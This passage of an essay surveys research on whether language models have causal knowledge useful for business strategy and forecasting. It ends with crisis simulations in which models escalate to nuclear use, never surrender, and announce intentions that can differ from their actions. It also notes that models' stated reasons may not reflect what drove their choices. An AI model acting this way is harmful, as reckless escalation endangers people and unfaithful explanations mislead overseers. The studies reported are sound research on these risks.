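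The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Kıcıman and co-authors gave their models names but no measurements, so the models had to rely on what they had learned from text, as Zečević and co-authors would expect. Kıcıman and co-authors also found that the models could reproduce parts of the test set from memory, and they warned of unpredictable failures. Memorisation remains a difficulty in later research. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) checks whether models are familiar with published causal diagrams, but the check cannot establish whether a model memorised one.

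Facts that a language model repeats from its training text can still be useful. The retailer with the store openings needed information from outside its data, and a model trained on many accounts of retail expansion may supply the general fact that managers open stores where they already expect demand. The board would still have to ask its own managers how they chose the cities.

### A proof that adaptable agents must learn causes

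Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to the best possible ones, the more accurate the model must be.

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a program decides whether a café should bring its tables in. Bringing them in costs 40 euros in lost sales, and leaving them out in the rain costs 100 euros, so the program should bring them in when the chance of rain is above 40 per cent. The program can read a barometer, and it usually rains when the needle points to "low".

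Now someone tells the program that a child has pushed the needle to "low". To find out what chance of rain, p, the program assumes in that case, researchers offer it a series of lotteries. With probability q, someone will soak the terrace with a hose, which does the same damage as rain. Otherwise, only the needle has moved. The chance of a soaking is

q + (1 − q) · p

If the program starts bringing the tables in when q passes 25 per cent, then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.40, so p is 20 per cent. If that is also the chance of rain on an ordinary day, we can infer from the program's choices that moving the needle does not cause rain. Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the causal structure by repeating this reasoning for other changes.

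The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent learns what has changed, as the program did about the needle.
- It decides well after a very large set of changes, including ones that fix each relevant variable at a chosen value.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision affects the payoff directly and does not alter the other variables that determine it, as with the café's tables.

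A market entry breaks the last assumption because it may change competitors' prices. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the theorem to such decisions. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two co-authors reached a related result for agents that can achieve many goals requiring several steps, but the result assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely and that the environment's rules never change.

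Nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions. A high score on a few hundred questions does not establish that the model has learned the causes, because the questions cover far fewer changes than the proof requires. The theorem also does not explain where an agent gets its causal knowledge. An agent trained only on the retailer's past store openings could not adapt correctly in both of the possible worlds described earlier, because both produce the same data. The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent with a good causal model will describe it accurately when asked for reasons.

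The theorem undermines the broad idea that a machine trained on data could never have causal knowledge, provided that some machine can adapt as well as the theorem requires. It does not refute Zečević and co-authors, who were writing about existing language models.

### Ranking business models and finding analogies

Anil Doshi and co-authors (2025) tested whether language models could judge business models, a task closer to strategy than solving puzzles with exact answers. In each of two studies, they compared the language models' rankings of 60 business models with those of human experts. The language models had written the proposals in one study, and people had submitted them to a competition in the other.

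Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many from different models, roles and prompts, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations reduces random errors. If a model picks the better of two proposals 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority choice across 25 attempts will be right about 85 per cent of the time. Combining evaluations does not remove errors that every attempt shares, such as a preference for fashionable ideas.

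Agreement with experts is also a limited measure of success, because the experts had not seen how these businesses would perform and might prefer fashionable ideas too. A company could use a language model to get something similar to an expert panel's opinion cheaply, but it would not know whether the panel was right.

In 2026, the journal *Strategy Science* published a special issue on AI. Its introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, describes several tests of AI on strategic tasks.

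Allen and McDonald had language models play business simulations with uncertain conditions, moves they could not undo and delayed results. Newer models made much better strategic decisions overall, but the most advanced ones had become worse at managing uncertainty. A simulation gives every decision a score, which real strategy lacks. These simulations also had no true competition among several players.

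Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at finding past business situations that resembled a current one. People missed many valid analogies but seldom chose a bad one. The language models found nearly all the valid analogies but also proposed many bad ones that were superficially convincing. A retailer could therefore ask a model which past market entries resemble its own and have experienced managers reject the poor matches. The managers would have to check that the same causes were at work in both markets, not just that both had many online orders.

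Kumar and colleagues found that machine-learning models could beat human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react to acquisitions. The models had many past deals to learn from, which makes acquisitions an unusually favourable case. The market's reaction reflects what investors expect, so predicting it correctly does not show that the acquisition will succeed.

Access to a capable language model may not improve people's judgement. In a study by Kanis and colleagues, people given access to a model considered more aspects of a strategic problem but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

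### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments measure success more clearly because the outcomes eventually become known. The forecasting website Metaculus holds a Cup each season. Participants estimate the probabilities of future events, so a model cannot have read the answers. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup. According to reports in September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time.

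A single Cup has only a few dozen questions, so winning takes some luck as well as skill. Even so, AI systems can now evidently compete with very good human forecasters, and a board that wants to know whether a government will fall or a currency will lose value has good reason to consult such a system.

A question about the board's own decision is different. Suppose retailers like this one do confidential research before they enter a country, and enter only if the research is encouraging. Suppose also that 70 per cent of entries would make a profit if the research was encouraging, but only 30 per cent if it was discouraging. A forecaster who has not seen the research and is asked "If the retailer enters, will it make a profit?" should answer 70 per cent, because entering would be a sign that the research was encouraging.

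If the board enters despite discouraging research, its chance of a profit is 30 per cent. Even if the forecaster scored perfectly on such questions in tournaments, a board that took the 70 per cent forecast as the effect of its decision would be wrong. In Pearl's notation, the forecast is P(profit | entry), but the board needs P(profit | do(entry)) given what it knows.

Forecasts of experiments avoid this problem. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and co-authors asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States that had measured 476 effects. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.85, and it was no weaker for experiments that had not yet been published. The experimenters had assigned people at random, so predicting these results means predicting what an action causes.

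This is probably the best evidence that language models have useful causal knowledge about people. However, the actions were small, such as showing someone a message, and the results were survey answers given within minutes. The evidence is more useful to a retailer for wording an advertisement than for predicting how a competitor will react over five years.

### Whether strategy needs a theory

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that better prediction of this kind will not be enough for strategy. AI systems learn from past data and favour what was common in it. People can form a causal theory about something that has never happened, then act to produce the evidence for it. They use the theory to decide which data to look for, and at first it may conflict with most of the data available.

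Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900, there was plenty of evidence that heavier-than-air flight would not work, including failed machines and the opinions of eminent scientists. They argue that an AI trained on everything written at the time would have predicted more failure. The Wrights instead divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, worked out what each required and tested their ideas in a wind tunnel.

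The example is more persuasive as an account of how the Wrights succeeded than as a guide to how a board should decide. Many inventors had theories of flight that conflicted with the evidence, and most of them were wrong. A forecaster who bet against all of them would have been wrong about the Wrights but had an excellent record overall. Having a theory helped the Wrights because they could test it cheaply with gliders and try again after a crash.

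In a different kind of reply in the special issue, Felipe Csaszar argues that the decisive question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to better results. The editors point out that speech recognition and game playing advanced when programs could improve against a clear score, often without copying human theories. They expect companies to hand strategic decisions to AI first where performance is easiest to measure, and they leave open whether AI will need to reason causally to make those decisions.

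Game-playing programs also weaken the claim that AI can only learn from records of the past. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, yet it found strategies that surprised grandmasters. It learned from millions of games with known results, and a retailer cannot repeat market entries in this way.

Felin and Holweg's argument therefore works best against a system that predicts from a fixed set of records, such as a model trained on forty market entries. It is weaker against an AI that can propose an experiment and learn from the result. Recent models have also succeeded with unfamiliar causal structures, which makes it harder to argue that they only recombine old associations, although they were given the structures. No published test has yet shown a language model forming a new causal theory of a market that proved right over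 several years.

Nobody has tested whether boards that rely on AI would gradually stop producing new theories of their own. Neshenko and Ryall's theoretical model in the special issue suggests they might. In the model, AI systems that learn from feedback settle into stable patterns of competition in which innovation stops until people introduce new ideas.

### Crisis simulations

A war between nuclear powers offers even fewer chances to learn from experience, so researchers have simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had language models run eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, copies of the same model controlled all eight for 14 turns and chose among 27 actions, which ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular conflict.

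All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Some models justified escalation as deterrence or as a way to strike first. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training gave much stranger reasons, including that its country had nuclear weapons and so should use them.

Benjamin Jensen and co-authors (2025) used 400 scenarios written by experts instead of a continuing game. The seven models they tested differed considerably in how often they recommended escalation. The models also tended to recommend less aggressive actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A government would want to know about this tendency before asking a model for advice, even though an adviser might have good reasons to treat countries differently.

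In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender. The models wrote at length about credibility, deception and what their opponents believed.

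This reasoning is more sophisticated than that of the 2023 models, but it is weak evidence of why a model acted, since stated reasons can leave out what determined the answer. It also does not show that the models understood what their actions would cause, because a model trained on many texts about nuclear strategy can write like a strategist even when its predictions are unsound.

The simulations also provide little evidence of how often real decisions would go wrong. The designers decide which actions are available, what counts as winning and how opponents react. Listing nuclear strikes among the moves encourages players to use them, and a language model loses nothing by doing so. It may also treat the prompt as fiction, in which crises usually get worse. The 21 games between three models are therefore not a representative sample of real crises.

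Comparing models with people in the same game removes some of these doubts. In 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors gave models and more than 200 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed on important individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices. However, nobody knows how closely the experts' choices in a game match what they would do in a war.
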